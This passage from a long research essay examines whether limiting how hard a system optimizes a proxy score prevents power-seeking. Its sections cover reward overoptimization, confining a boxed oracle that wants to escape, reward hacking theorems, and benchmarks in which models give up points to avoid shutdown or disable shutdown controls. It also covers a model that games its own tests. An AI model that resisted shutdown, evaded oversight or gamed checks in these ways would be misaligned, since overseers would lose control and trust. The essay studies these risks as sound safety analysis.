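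Gao and colleagues also trained the writer by reinforcement learning to pursue the proxy score. The gold score then followed a different law, d(α − β ln d), and the writer moved much further from its starting point for the same gain. A limit of 10 nats therefore has quite a different effect on a trained system than on best-of-n. These results don't cover systems that actively manipulate their scores, because the models in the experiment were too weak to do so. Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold once models can.

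### More data raises the ceiling slowly

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the peak depends on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the system may use, the achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The gain from selection is capped by the lower of two limits. If K is small, the system has to stay so close to the source that it can't favour good answers much. If M is small, the score carries too little information to make further selection worthwhile. In the simplified model behind the law, true values are independent normal draws, and each comparison gives information only about the two answers in it, so M comparisons cover at most 2M answers. The best of 2M normal draws is at most √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations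 above average, so the gain can't exceed that amount however hard the system searches. This limit grows slowly with M, and the same slow growth makes the optimizer's curse increase gradually.

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they drew 8,192 answers, and they recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-n reached at any n up to 8,192.

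For the smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 80% for a curve proportional to √M and 57% for a straight line. The evidence for taking the square root of ln M is weaker, since plain ln M explained 99.0%, but it was clearer for the two larger proxies. The pattern also held with noisy training data in which a third of the labels differed from the gold model's, though the fits were a little looser.

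If the law held exactly, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. Even that may be optimistic for a real agency, because Aouad and colleagues found each peak by checking the gold scores, and an agency that could check the true value of thousands of plans wouldn't need a proxy.

Their mathematics also helps explain why scores fall after the peak. The upper limit on the gain levels off but never declines. Aouad and colleagues show that a system can get close to this limit by using a score equal to each answer's expected true value, given all the comparisons. This is Smith and Winkler's sceptical adjustment in its ideal form. If a score is the expected true value given all the evidence, picking a higher score can't lower true value on average, whatever n is. A decline therefore means that the score overestimates some of the candidates it ranks highly.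 Getting the adjustment right requires knowing how reliable each score is, which is hardest for actions that nobody has tried.

### What a rising gold score can hide

These experiments measure the quality of answers to questions and instructions, not how often the selected action gains power, so the curves give no direct evidence about power-seeking.

Measuring the gold score could even make choosing emergency powers look like success. Suppose the agency repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues on its own plans, with reported infections as the proxy and actual infections as the gold standard. Changing what gets reported would improve the proxy score but worsen the gold score, contributing to the familiar decline. Emergency powers would improve both scores, so the gold curve would look better the more often selection picked them.

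The peak is therefore a poor guide to how many draws are safe. In the invented example, it comes at 147 draws. If plans for emergency powers make up one in 10,000 draws from the source and score highest, best-of-147 picks one about 1.5% of the time. To study this, researchers would have to vary n and count how many of the chosen plans leave the system with lasting control, in addition to any measure of how well those plans work.

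### Softer selection

One way to reduce overoptimization is to sometimes pick a candidate that doesn't have the highest score. Soft best-of-n draws n candidates and picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^(b × score). When b = 0, all candidates are equally likely, and as b grows, the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. If b = 1 and three candidates score 1, 2 and 3, their probabilities of being picked are 9%, 24% and 67%.

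Aouad and colleagues tested an idealised version by applying these weights to all 8,192 answers to each prompt. The peak gain grew with the amount of data as it did for best-of-n, with almost identical fits. Gao and colleagues tried a related approach in reinforcement learning, penalising the writer for moving away from the source. The penalty had much the same effect as stopping the training early, and did not measurably improve the gold score at a given divergence. These results suggest that softer selection has mostly the same effect as a smaller n.

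Soft best-of-n also gives little protection against enormous errors. If a fourth candidate had a mistaken score of 100, the method with b = 1 would pick it almost every time. A ceiling on the score does help here, because the method uses the size of each score as well as its rank. With a ceiling of 3, that candidate and the best ordinary one would each have about a 40% chance of being picked.

### Asking several models

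Another remedy is to score each candidate with several models and distrust scores on which they disagree. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained groups of five proxy models on the same data, giving each a different random starting point and order of examples. They compared taking the average score, taking the lowest score, and subtracting half the variance from the average to penalize disagreement.

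The difference shows up when one model makes a large mistake, as in this invented example.

| Plan | Scores from five models | Average | Lowest | Average minus half the variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2.0 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Unusual | 9, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |

Averaging picks the unusual plan because of a single mistaken score. The other two rules pick the ordinary one.

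Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and drew up to 12,500 answers per prompt. With accurate training labels, all three methods avoided overoptimization and reached gold scores up to about 30% higher than the average for a single proxy. When the researchers made 25% of the labels wrong to imitate disagreement between human judges, the improvement reached about 75%. In that test, plain averaging still overoptimized, but the two more cautious methods did not.

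These percentages compare the methods at the largest number of draws, where any single proxy that was overoptimized had already passed its peak. Drawing fewer candidates would recover part of the benefit with much less computation. The advantage of the cautious methods is that the agency doesn't need to know where the peak is.

Groups of reward models work only if their members make different mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal, 2023) found that these groups reduce overoptimization but don't eliminate it, because all the members can share an error. Groups whose models had separate pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text, worked better than groups whose models differed only in their final training. Coste and colleagues' experiment used the second, less effective kind.

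Penalizing disagreement among predictors also doesn't rule out a power-seeking plan that works. If five accurate predictors all forecast that emergency powers would cut infections to 50,000, the penalty is zero and the plan keeps its high score. The score would fall only if there were uncertainty about what the powers would do.

### Pessimistic selection

Huang and colleagues take a different approach, which limits how far selection can move towards rare candidates. They prove that best-of-n can be close to ideal if the source proposes good answers often enough and n is just right, but that its results get worse once n passes a critical point. Some loss is unavoidable for any method. Let ε² be the score's average squared error on the source's proposals, and let C be the factor by which the ideal choice raises an answer's probability, averaged over the answers it picks. Whatever method someone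 uses, there are cases in which it falls short of the ideal by at least

¼ · √(C · ε²).

With C = 100 and a typical error of 0.1, the shortfall is 0.25, which is a quarter of the range if true values run from 0 to 1. A small average error can do more damage when a system depends more on rare answers.

The InferenceTimePessimism algorithm subtracts a penalty that grows with C. Under this penalty, the best weighting ignores candidates below some threshold score and weights those above it by how far they exceed it. The algorithm approximates these weights by drawing candidates from the source and randomly accepting or rejecting them. The weights grow more slowly with the score than the exponential weights of soft best-of-n, which let a single extreme score dominate.

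Huang and colleagues prove that, beyond a point set by the size of the penalty, drawing more samples no longer makes the results worse. They tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, using an imperfect reward model as the score. As n increased, best-of-n's accuracy rose and then fell, while their method's accuracy rose and levelled off. The scores of the answers their method chose also levelled off, whereas best-of-n kept choosing answers that scored higher but were wrong more often. Someone still has to choose the size of the penalty, and one that is too large loses most of the benefit of selection.

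This kind of limit also applies to plans whose high scores are correct, unlike a penalty for disagreement. Suppose scores lie between 0 and 1, and the penalty is 0.05 times C. Then the algorithm's target weights make no action more than 11 times as likely as it was in the source, however many candidates the system draws. If the source proposes emergency powers once in 10,000 draws, the system would pick them at most about 0.11% of the time.

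## Does a short list written by people keep power-gaining plans out?

A cap on how strongly a system selects still leaves some chance that it picks a rare bad plan. A list that people write and read can rule out power-gaining plans. If no item on the list gains power, the system can't choose a plan that does, however wrong the score and the forecasts are, though it may still choose the worst item on the list.

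Checking a short list also takes much less work than testing a model on tens of thousands of proposals. If the list has ten measures, the health agency can have a lawyer and an epidemiologist go through each one. Since officials thought of every item, the system also can't pick a plan that people couldn't have come up with, though this excludes good plans along with bad ones.

### Answers from a fixed set

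The idea of restricting a powerful AI to a few approved answers predates today's language models. In *Leakproofing the singularity*, Yampolskiy (2011) proposed a confinement protocol in which people ask a superintelligent AI only questions they could eventually answer themselves. For example, a scientist with two equally promising cures for cancer, each needing three years of work, might ask which to try first. The answer fits in one bit, and a wrong one would waste three years. Few of a health agency's decisions are like this, because its options differ in how much harm they could do.

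Armstrong (2017), in *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles*, works out what a short list achieves against a hostile oracle. An oracle is an AI allowed only to answer questions. Armstrong assumes that this one is arbitrarily intelligent and has the goal of escaping confinement, and that some argument would persuade its user, Alice, to release it. To make the problem precise, he replaces the argument with a secret key of |K| bits. An eavesdropper, Eve, hears everything that Alice hears, and the oracle gets the maximum reward if Eve learns the key.

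Alice's defence is to write a list L of permitted answers and accept nothing else. An answer from the list carries at most log₂|L| bits, so it can't convey the key if

|L| ≪ 2^|K|.

An answer chosen from a list of 1,000 companies can carry about 10 bits. If the key has six bits, Armstrong counts any list of fewer than 32 options as safe. The oracle maximizes only its reward for the current question, so when it can't pass on the key, its best strategy is to give the answer that earns the most reward.

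Alice doesn't know how long the key is. It could be very short if a few bits could exploit a flaw in the confinement, or very long if the oracle has to convince many sceptics who each have a veto. She must also settle the reward for each answer before she asks for the next, because several short answers can add up to a long message.

The bound limits how much information an answer can communicate, not what happens when somebody acts on it. Each answer from a list of four measures carries two bits, even if the answer is "obtain lasting emergency powers". Armstrong's design keeps Alice safe only if she can safely act on every answer in L, and she can't use the bound to decide which answers are safe to act on.

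A short list removes most opportunities for persuasion. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) warns that an oracle with a lot of freedom in how it phrases an answer may choose a phrasing that makes the answer come true, but merely choosing from a list can have a similar effect. In one of Armstrong's simulations, a small neural network receives a list of 14 lettered companies and names the one it expects to be most profitable. Naming a company adds 10 to its profit if its letter is in an odd position in the alphabet (A, C, E and so on) and subtracts 10 otherwise. Expected profits fall by 1 with each letter, so the network can turn a company well behind the leader into the winner by naming it. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) raises the same concern about oracles in general, and repeats an older argument that isolating a misaligned oracle gives little guarantee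 of safety.

### Letting people suggest the options

Armstrong had considered human-written lists two years earlier, in *Chatbots or set answers, not WBEs* (2015), while looking for a way to keep an AI's answers close to what something other than the AI could have produced. (WBEs are whole brain emulations, or simulated human minds.) If the question is which of 1,000 stocks will rise the most, a program that picks at random provides an exact baseline, because it gives each answer with probability 1/1,000. Armstrong later added an option in which internet users submit answers and the AI selects the best one. If the AI is off, a submission is chosen at random instead.

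The n-fold bound applies here too, with n as the number of submissions, so the scheme helps only if harmful submissions are rare.

In a comment on Armstrong's post, Ryan Carey described "multiple choice AI (with human-suggested options)" as the most obvious way to avoid unhumanlike behaviour. Carey also suggested a variant in which the AI first searches freely for a solution and then picks the human proposal nearest to it. This variant would weaken the protection, because if the free search produces a plan to take control of the health service, the nearest human proposal is likely to be the one that involves gaining the most power.

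Carey noted that Christiano preferred a more elaborate combination of imitation and optimisation. In Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*, a person called Hugh and an AI called Arthur both perform a task, and a second AI, Eva, tries to tell their outputs apart. Arthur tries only to pass for Hugh, while Hugh does the task in whatever way Arthur can most easily copy. Arthur can therefore learn to do the task only in ways open to both of them, so it may end up less capable than either could be alone. Only Hugh chooses anything for its consequences. A multiple-choice AI also starts from human proposals, but then applies the highest-score rule to them.

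### Why a finite set helps in theory

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, provide formal support for restricting the options. They call a score and a true value "hackable" on a set of policies if switching from one policy to another can raise the score while lowering the true value. Writing J_S for the expected score and J_V for the expected true value, this means that the set contains policies π and π′ with

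J_S(π) < J_S(π′) and J_V(π) > J_V(π′).

A score is unhackable on a set of policies if switching to a higher-scoring policy in the set never makes things worse. Suppose a robot can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, and its owner values all three equally. A score that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer.

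When every policy is available, including those that act at random, a score is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true value does, or if either the score or the true value is the same for every policy. To see why, consider the health agency's invented figures, and suppose for now that the agency cares only about actual infections but scores reported ones.

| Plan | Reported infections | Actual infections |
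|---|---|---|
| Longer clinic hours | 95,000 | 170,000 |
| Vaccination drive | 70,000 | 140,000 |
| Emergency powers | 25,000 | 50,000 |
| Emergency powers with probability 30%, otherwise clinic hours | 74,000 | 134,000 |

Both counts rank the first three plans in the same order, so the score is unhackable on that list. The random mixture in the last row breaks the agreement, because it does worse than the vaccination drive on reported infections but better on actual ones. Skalse and colleagues use mixtures like this to prove the result for policies that can depend on past events, and a different argument for policies that depend only on the current situation. Keeping only policies that nearly maximise the score, or only those that are nearly deterministic, doesn't avoid the problem.

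According to the original theorem, every finite set of policies has a score that is unhackable, ranks the policies differently from the true value, and doesn't rate them all equally. The proof gradually changes the true value function towards one that reverses some comparison, and stops when two policies tie. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the theorem needs an extra condition. Each policy can be represented as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state, and these points must not all lie on one line. A list of two policies always fails this condition because two points always lie on a line. A score that rates the two policies differently must either agree with the true value's ranking or reverse it.

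Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the optimisation. But a finite set can still be very large. Ten situations with five possible actions in each give about 9.8 million deterministic policies, and the theorem applies to a search through all of them.

The result also guarantees only that some safe score exists, and the agency may be using a different one. A score that ranked three measures at random would match the true ranking one time in six. With ten measures, the chance would be one in 3.6 million. Real scores are much better than random, and an agency that takes only the top item doesn't need the rest of the ranking to be right. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict.

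A score can pass the test and still favour emergency powers, as reported infections do on the list of three plans in the table above. The theorem treats whatever function people label "true" as correct. If that function also included the public's ability to overrule the agency, emergency powers might fall to last place and make the score hackable.

A short list gives less protection when the forecasts are wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* is about when a faulty predictor could favour one policy although another would do better. On large sets of policies, such reversals are essentially unavoidable, as they are for faulty scores. On finite sets, the conditions that guarantee a safe score don't guarantee a safe substitute for the true forecasting model. The proof for scores relies on expected value changing in proportion to the rewards, but expected value doesn't change in proportion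 to a predictor's probabilities. The agency therefore has to check the forecasts for its ten measures even if it trusts its score.

### Power-gaining items that people write

Officials also propose plans that gain power, often because such plans work. Suppose ten officials each contribute one measure, and each has an independent 2% chance of proposing lasting powers for the agency. About 18% of lists would then include at least one such measure. Omohundro and Bostrom's argument gives reason to expect that it will often score highest. If it always did, the loop would choose a power-gaining measure about 18% of the time, and a reviewer who caught nine in ten of these measures would cut that to about 2%.

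Reviewers need a clear test, such as removing any measure that the legislature couldn't reverse within a year without the agency's cooperation. They also shouldn't be the people who would hold the new powers. Some cases would still be borderline, such as a national database of patient records, which might help doctors trace infections but would also give the agency lasting power over hospitals that depend on it.

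### Items that leave the real choice for later

"Run a campaign" looks like one option, but the people who carry it out could do it in many ways. The forecast for a vague item a is an average over the ways k in which they might do so:

P(o | do(a)) = Σ P(k | a) · P(o | do(k)),

where the sum runs over k. Suppose a poster campaign would lead to 160,000 actual infections, while a campaign backed by compulsory vaccination orders would lead to 80,000. If the predictor considers the two equally likely, the forecast is 120,000, which beats the vaccination drive's 140,000. The loop then chooses the campaign partly because it might turn into compulsion, even though nobody put compulsion on the list. Five items with 20 possible versions each amount to 100 plans, and reviewers may have considered only a handful of them.

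The remedy is to specify each option fully. "Run a campaign" becomes "put up these posters in these clinics until 31 March, for no more than £2 million, using no new legal powers". Staff who want to do anything else have to submit it as a new option. This works well for posters but badly for a year-long response to an unfamiliar disease, because nobody can write instructions for every situation in advance. Somebody has to keep some discretion, and reviewers can then approve only the limits of that discretion.

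Including the option "Let the system plan the response" removes the list's protection entirely. If that system uses the same predictor and score but searches all possible plans, it can always adopt one of the other listed measures. Its expected score should therefore be at least as good as theirs, apart from any resources or time spent on planning, so such an option will tend to be chosen from any list that includes it.

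Such items can be harder to spot than this one. "Buy an automated outbreak-management service" may leave the search to a supplier's software, and "appoint a commissioner to take all necessary measures" leaves it to a person. To prevent this, the agency can require every item to name the actions people will take, and use planning systems only to suggest entries for the next list. Those suggestions need the same checks as any other machine-generated candidates.

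### When forecasts influence the authors

Officials who saw last year's forecasts know which kinds of measures scored well. If "change what gets reported" came first, several of them may propose versions of it this year. The list has then been partly selected for high scores before the loop compares anything. The agency can reduce this by having people write their suggestions before they see any forecasts, and by not telling them how rejected items scored. But hiding all forecasts would also keep officials from learning which honest measures don't work.

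The predictor may also have an incentive to influence the people who write the list if its training rewards accuracy on outcomes that its own forecasts affect. Armstrong's counterfactual oracle removes this incentive. A rare, random "erasure" event hides the oracle's answer from everybody, and the oracle is rewarded for accuracy only when this happens. Its reward is I_E · S(F, o), where I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 otherwise, and S measures how well the answer o matches the quantity F. The oracle's best strategy is therefore to forecast what would happen if nobody read its answer.

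In a simulation with the same 26 companies, publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the forecast. For example, a company that would have made a profit of 6 made 7.8 if the published forecast was 6. A network that learned only from erased rounds got better at predicting profits in those rounds, but its error on published forecasts never fell below a certain level.

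This design removes the oracle's incentive to manipulate people, but people still read most of its forecasts and may react to them. The design is also awkward for a health agency, because if the erasure hides a forecast about a vaccination drive, the agency can check that forecast only if it decides to run the drive without seeing the forecast.

### Language models with a fixed menu

An agency might ask a language model to choose from the list instead of applying a fixed rule. The model's own tendencies would then affect the choice.

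Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025), in *Beyond Mimicry*, gave eight models a game in which they could pick 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. They told each model to maximise its points, but warned that picking 3 would lead to a consequence such as shutdown, deletion or more human oversight. They varied the intensity of this consequence from 0 to 10 and collected 50 answers at each level. The table shows, for four of the models, the estimated intensity at which the model became as likely to avoid 3 as to pick it.

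| Model | Shutdown | Deletion | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Beyond 10 | 4.14 | No significant effect |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | No significant effect | 0.50 | No significant effect |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.99 | 4.50 | 3.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.49 | 1.05 | 8.45 |

Some models gave up points to avoid being shut down, even though their only stated goal was to score as many as possible. But the pattern varies so much between models that it's hard to infer any general drive. Mikaelson and colleagues judged that only five of the 48 combinations of model and consequence showed a coherent trade-off. All of these models are more than a year old.

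Wording may explain some of the results. The fitted curve for GPT-4o gives it only about a 10% chance of taking the third point in the shutdown game at intensity 0, where there was no threat of shutdown. The model may have been reacting to the word "shutdown" itself. The researchers also told models that the round was the final one, to test whether they were avoiding shutdown to earn points later. The resulting changes didn't fit a purely strategic explanation.

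*Survive at All Costs* (2026) tested models under threats to their survival with two-answer questions. On a sample of 50 cases, the researchers removed the listed answers and let five models respond freely. The rate of risky self-preserving behaviour stayed high, close to the rate with listed answers. This comparison is small, but it suggests that a short list does little good when it includes the risky action.

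Altering a model's internal activity can also change its choices. In *The Pain Axis* (2026), the model Qwen 2.5 32B could press one button to delete another model's weights or a second button to do nothing. It never chose deletion under normal conditions. It chose deletion 21% of the time when the researchers altered its internal activity in a random direction, and 58% of the time when they used a direction associated with pain. These deletions gained the model no power, but they show that a model can choose a harmful option even when a harmless one is available.

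Tests like these need controls because the order, wording and labels of the options can all bias a model's choice. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) therefore asked models to compare every pair of items in both orders and with four different wordings. Even a consistent answer may not reveal a motive. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) made a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in shutdown scenarios, but cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't show that the model aims to preserve itself.

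Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Instrumental Choices*, instead gave ten models realistic computer tasks with no fixed list of options. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as disabling a shutdown control or moving credits from another team's budget. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs (5.1%), and two Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of those runs.

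Stressing that success was critical made little difference, but blocking the official procedure raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points. A list of safe measures could create a similar situation if none of them can achieve what the agency demands. The staff or software carrying out the chosen measure would then have more reason to go beyond it, so the people writing the list should include at least one harmless option that can do the job, or lower the target.

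## What happens when small choices are repeated?

Reviewing ten measures covers one decision, but a health agency makes decisions all year. Suppose it picks one of four approved measures every month. There are 4¹², or about 16.8 million, possible sequences of measures over the year, and nobody has reviewed those sequences even if reviewers have read all four measures carefully. In general, k options at each of T steps give k^T possible sequences, so weekly choices from the same four measures give 4⁵², or about 2 × 10³¹.

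Whether the loop searches these sequences depends on how far ahead its forecasts go. If each forecast stops at the end of the month, the loop picks the option with the best forecast for that month. A forecast for the whole year has to include what the agency will do later, and an accurate predictor will expect the same loop to make those choices. In December, the loop takes the best of its four options. The November forecasts already include that choice, so the loop picks the November measure that leads to the best result over both months. The same reasoning applies to each earlier month, back to January. The loop ends up with a plan at least as good as the best of the 16.8 million sequences, although it never compares more than four forecasts at a time.

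For the same reason, the theorems on power-seeking don't require many options at each step. Turner and colleagues count the situations an agent can end up in, not the moves it has at each moment, so their result holds in Pac-Man, where the player never has more than four moves. The result does require the agent to look ahead. If the discount rate is zero, an agent at the junction in their example cares only about the reward in the next state. With independent random rewards, it is then equally likely to prefer left or right, however many states each direction leads to.

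### A gateway on the list

Suppose a list contains four final outcomes and one gateway, such as lasting emergency powers, that leads to a second list of 16 other outcomes. Each of the 20 outcomes has an independent random score between 0 and 1. If the loop will also make the later choice, and the forecast takes this into account, the gateway scores as high as the best of its 16 outcomes. The loop therefore picks the gateway whenever the best of all 20 outcomes is on the second list, which happens 16/20, or 80%, of the time. If a fifth final outcome replaced the gateway, the loop would pick it 20% of the time.

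Now suppose somebody else will make the later choice at random. The gateway's forecast score is then the average of 16 scores, which is usually close to 1/2. If the average is m, the gateway beats all four final outcomes with probability m⁴. Averaged over the possible values of m, this probability is about 7%.

The table adds two cases in between, where the later choice is the best of a few outcomes drawn at random from the 16.

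| Outcomes compared in the later choice | Chance that the loop picks the gateway |
|---|---|
| 1 (a random choice) | 7% |
| 2 | 21% |
| 4 | 43% |
| 16 | 80% |

The first list has the same five items in every row, so its length is a poor measure of the risk. Who chooses next, and how they choose, matters at least as much.

An agency with a known score would see the same effect in its forecasts. In the invented figures from earlier, emergency powers cut actual infections to 50,000 because the agency would use them to do that. If the legislature had to approve each use and often refused, the forecast might be 150,000, and the vaccination drive would be chosen because its forecast is 140,000. But this works only if the legislature keeps control. If the powers would let the agency bypass it, an accurate predictor will forecast 50,000 again.

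### Removing the incentive to plan ahead

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to train AI agents that removes the reward for setting up later steps. The method targets undesired strategies that earn a high reward through several steps, at least two of which are necessary together but not sufficient alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such strategies because it credits each action with the rewards that come later. MONA credits an action only with its immediate reward and an overseer's judgement of how useful it will be in future, made without seeing what the action led to.

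Farquhar and colleagues prove that ordinary training gives an agent an incentive to control every later state and reward, while MONA limits that incentive to the current ones. In one experiment, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, so its programs got high rewards but did badly on better tests. With MONA, its measured reward was lower but its programs were much better. The multi-step cheating could return when the overseer's approval depended on outcomes.

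The health agency could borrow this idea by ending each forecast before its next decision and asking officials to judge how a measure would affect later months. A national patient database would then rank highly only if it helped this month or the officials could see a good use for it. This change wouldn't stop a single measure that gains power and cuts infections within the month. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that MONA doesn't solve the single-step problem, and that an agent still has an incentive to mislead whoever gives the approval.

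### Adding up the risk

The n-fold bound limits the risk of a single choice to n · p. Over T choices, the chance of picking at least one is no more than the sum of the separate chances, so

P(at least one harmful action) ≤ T · n · p.

With ten draws a week and a p of 1 in 10,000, the ceiling rises from 0.1% for one decision to 5.2% for a year and 52% for ten years. The value of p has to be the highest rate in any situation the agency might reach. For example, officials may propose emergency powers once in 10,000 times in a normal week but once in 50 during an epidemic, and an earlier choice may have made the epidemic more likely.

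Better models can cause harm in far fewer tasks. Styles and Miller (2026) report in *WorkBench Revisited* that unintended harmful actions in office tasks, such as emailing the wrong person, fell from 26% of tasks for GPT-4 in 2024 to 1.9% for Claude Fable 5. The share of tasks completed rose from 43% to 98%. These actions were mistakes, not attempts to gain power, but their decline shows that harm doesn't have to increase with ability. Even so, if each task independently had a 1.9% chance of a harmful action, a run of 52 tasks would have a 63% chance of including at least one.

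### Harm assembled from harmless steps

That bound doesn't help when no single step is harmful. Suppose the agency sets up a patient database, requires hospitals to use it, moves their payments onto it, takes over their purchasing and then closes the old systems. A reviewer might reasonably approve each step, but after the fifth, no hospital can operate without the agency.

Because the n-fold bound applies at every step, best-of-n can make a sequence of T steps up to n^T times as likely as it was in the source. Adding up all the harmful sequences gives

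P(harmful sequence with selection) ≤ n^T · P(harmful sequence from the source alone).

With ten draws at each of five steps, the factor is 100,000. If the source proposes each step in the hospital plan one time in 16 when its turn comes, all five steps would happen in order about once in a million times without selection. The table shows how selection changes this if the next step in the plan scores highest whenever the source proposes it. The last column shows a single choice among complete five-step plans, assuming the hospital plan scores highest.

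| Draws | Best of n at each of five steps | Best of n complete plans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 0.0001% |
| 2 | 0.003% | 0.0002% |
| 10 | 2.4% | 0.001% |
| 50 | 82% | 0.005% |

Drawing ten proposals at each of five steps uses 50 proposals, the same number as choosing once among 50 complete plans, but it is about 500 times as likely to produce the hospital plan. Approving a whole year's plan at once is therefore much safer in this respect, though the agency could not then respond to events during the year.

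KL divergence also adds up over the steps. Picking the best of ten every week for a year produces a total divergence of up to 73 nats. A single choice among complete plans would need about 10³² draws to reach that figure. Gao and colleagues tested far smaller divergences, so their curves are little guide to what a year of small selections would do.

Checking each step separately can miss a danger that depends on a combination. *SEAM* (2026) tests this with agents that operate a computer. An agent can notice the hazard, such as an allergy or a clash between two medicines, only by combining two harmless facts from different screens. GPT-6.1 Sol took the harmful action at most 5.5% of the time at its low setting and 0.6% at its high setting, but at the high setting it also finished only 15% to 38% of the matching tasks that contained no hazard. These are everyday hazards that a careful assistant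 would notice, whereas the reviewers of the hospital plan would have to connect decisions made months apart.

A better check might look at where the steps have led. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) compares two ways of keeping a system close to trusted behaviour when it is trained on an imperfect score. One penalises unusual actions, and the other penalises reaching an unusual mix of situations and actions. The tests used simulations of traffic, blood glucose control and a pandemic, as well as a language model. The second penalty gave better results on the true goal in every setting, while the first was sometimes hard to tune. For the health agency, this suggests checking each quarter whether its budget and legal powers have moved outside their normal range, even if every measure looked ordinary.

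This kind of limit can also block good changes. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) searched in each of four simple grid games for a penalty weight that would rank the best policy above both a safe starting policy and one that exploited the score. Often no such weight existed. Suppose the starting policy scores 10, a real improvement scores 15 at a distance of 4 from it, and an exploit scores 40 at a distance of 6. The improvement beats the starting policy only if the penalty is below 1.25 per unit of distance, and beats the exploit only if the penalty is above 12.5, so no weight ranks it first.

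### A test with menus written by people

MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark that Pan and colleagues released in 2023, gives some evidence about long series of choices from short menus. It contains 134 text adventure games with more than 572,000 scenes, and human authors wrote the choices. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes a scene in which an armed villain turns away from the player to face a rescuer. The player can shoot him, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. Eliminating him is one of the game's achievements, so an agent trained only to collect achievements has a reason to shoot.

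Labels on each scene record the player's physical and economic impact, effect on people's well-being and social influence. The power score adds these up over a whole game and is scaled so that an agent that picks at random scores 100. The score is only loosely related to power as the ability to reach many outcomes, because it counts the influence a player exerts and not the options it has but doesn't use. An agent that survives longer may also score higher because it passes through more scenes.

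*AI Deception* (2023) reports that in the original study, agents trained by reinforcement learning were the best at achieving their goals and also behaved unethically most often. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (Mujtaba, Hu and colleagues, 2025) repeated the comparison on ten of the games, training a separate agent for each. The last column counts acts such as lying, stealing and killing.

| Agent | Share of available points | Power | Violations |
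|---|---|---|---|
| Random choices | 12.0% | 100 | 100 |
| Trained for reward | 29.7% | 164 | 162 |
| Trained for reward, with a penalty for harmful actions | 27.7% | 106 | 106 |
| Llama 2 7B, a language model | 12.8% | 101 | 104 |
| Llama 2 7B, told to behave morally | 12.4% | 99 | 97 |

The agent trained for reward chose from the same short, human-written menus as the random agent, yet its power score was 64% higher, so limiting the options did not prevent power-seeking. Changing what the agent was trained to pursue worked much better. The penalty for harmful actions removed most of the extra power and reduced its points by only about 7%.

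Results varied greatly between games. For physical power, the reward-trained agent averaged 173 with a standard deviation of 193, so a few games that reward ruthlessness may account for much of the result. The games' writers also designed the menus to be exciting, and nobody had removed the dangerous options as a careful agency would. The experiment didn't vary the number of options, so it can't show whether three are safer than ten.

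Later language models have mostly stayed close to the random agent's power score. *Representation Engineering* (2023) reported scores of about 106 and 105 for two Llama 2 chat models, and about 100 for each after the researchers adjusted the models' internal activity to discourage power-seeking. The adjustment had little effect on the smaller model's reward and slightly raised the larger one's. In June 2026, Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, listed results for all 30 games in the test set, with random play scoring 100 on both power and achievements. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 99 for power and 134 for achievements, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 94 and 86, and the small open model Qwen3-4B scored 101 and 122.

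These results are only partly reassuring. *Porting MACHIAVELLI to Inspect* explains that each model played each game once and saw only the current scene, with no record of earlier ones. A model without that record can hardly carry out a plan over many scenes, which is how repeated choices become dangerous. The benchmark also replaces an unreadable answer with a random choice, which can pull a score towards 100. The tests don't include the more capable Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released a day later. A more informative test would give a current model a strong reason to win and compare its power scores with and without the full history of the game.

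## What does restriction cost, and is there a best amount of search?

A limit that excludes rare dangerous plans also excludes rare excellent ones. How much the health agency loses depends on how much the possible plans vary in true value.

Suppose true values follow a normal distribution and the score measures them perfectly. For large n, the best of n draws then beats an average draw by roughly √(2 ln n) standard deviations. The same slow growth caps the gain in the model of Aouad and colleagues. Each tenfold increase in n adds less than the one before, and the best of a million draws is only 4.86 standard deviations above average.

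The loss is much larger if a few plans are far better than the rest. In the last column of this table, one plan in 10,000 is a breakthrough worth 50 standard deviations, and the others are as before.

| Draws | Gain if all plans are ordinary | Gain if one in 10,000 is a breakthrough |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
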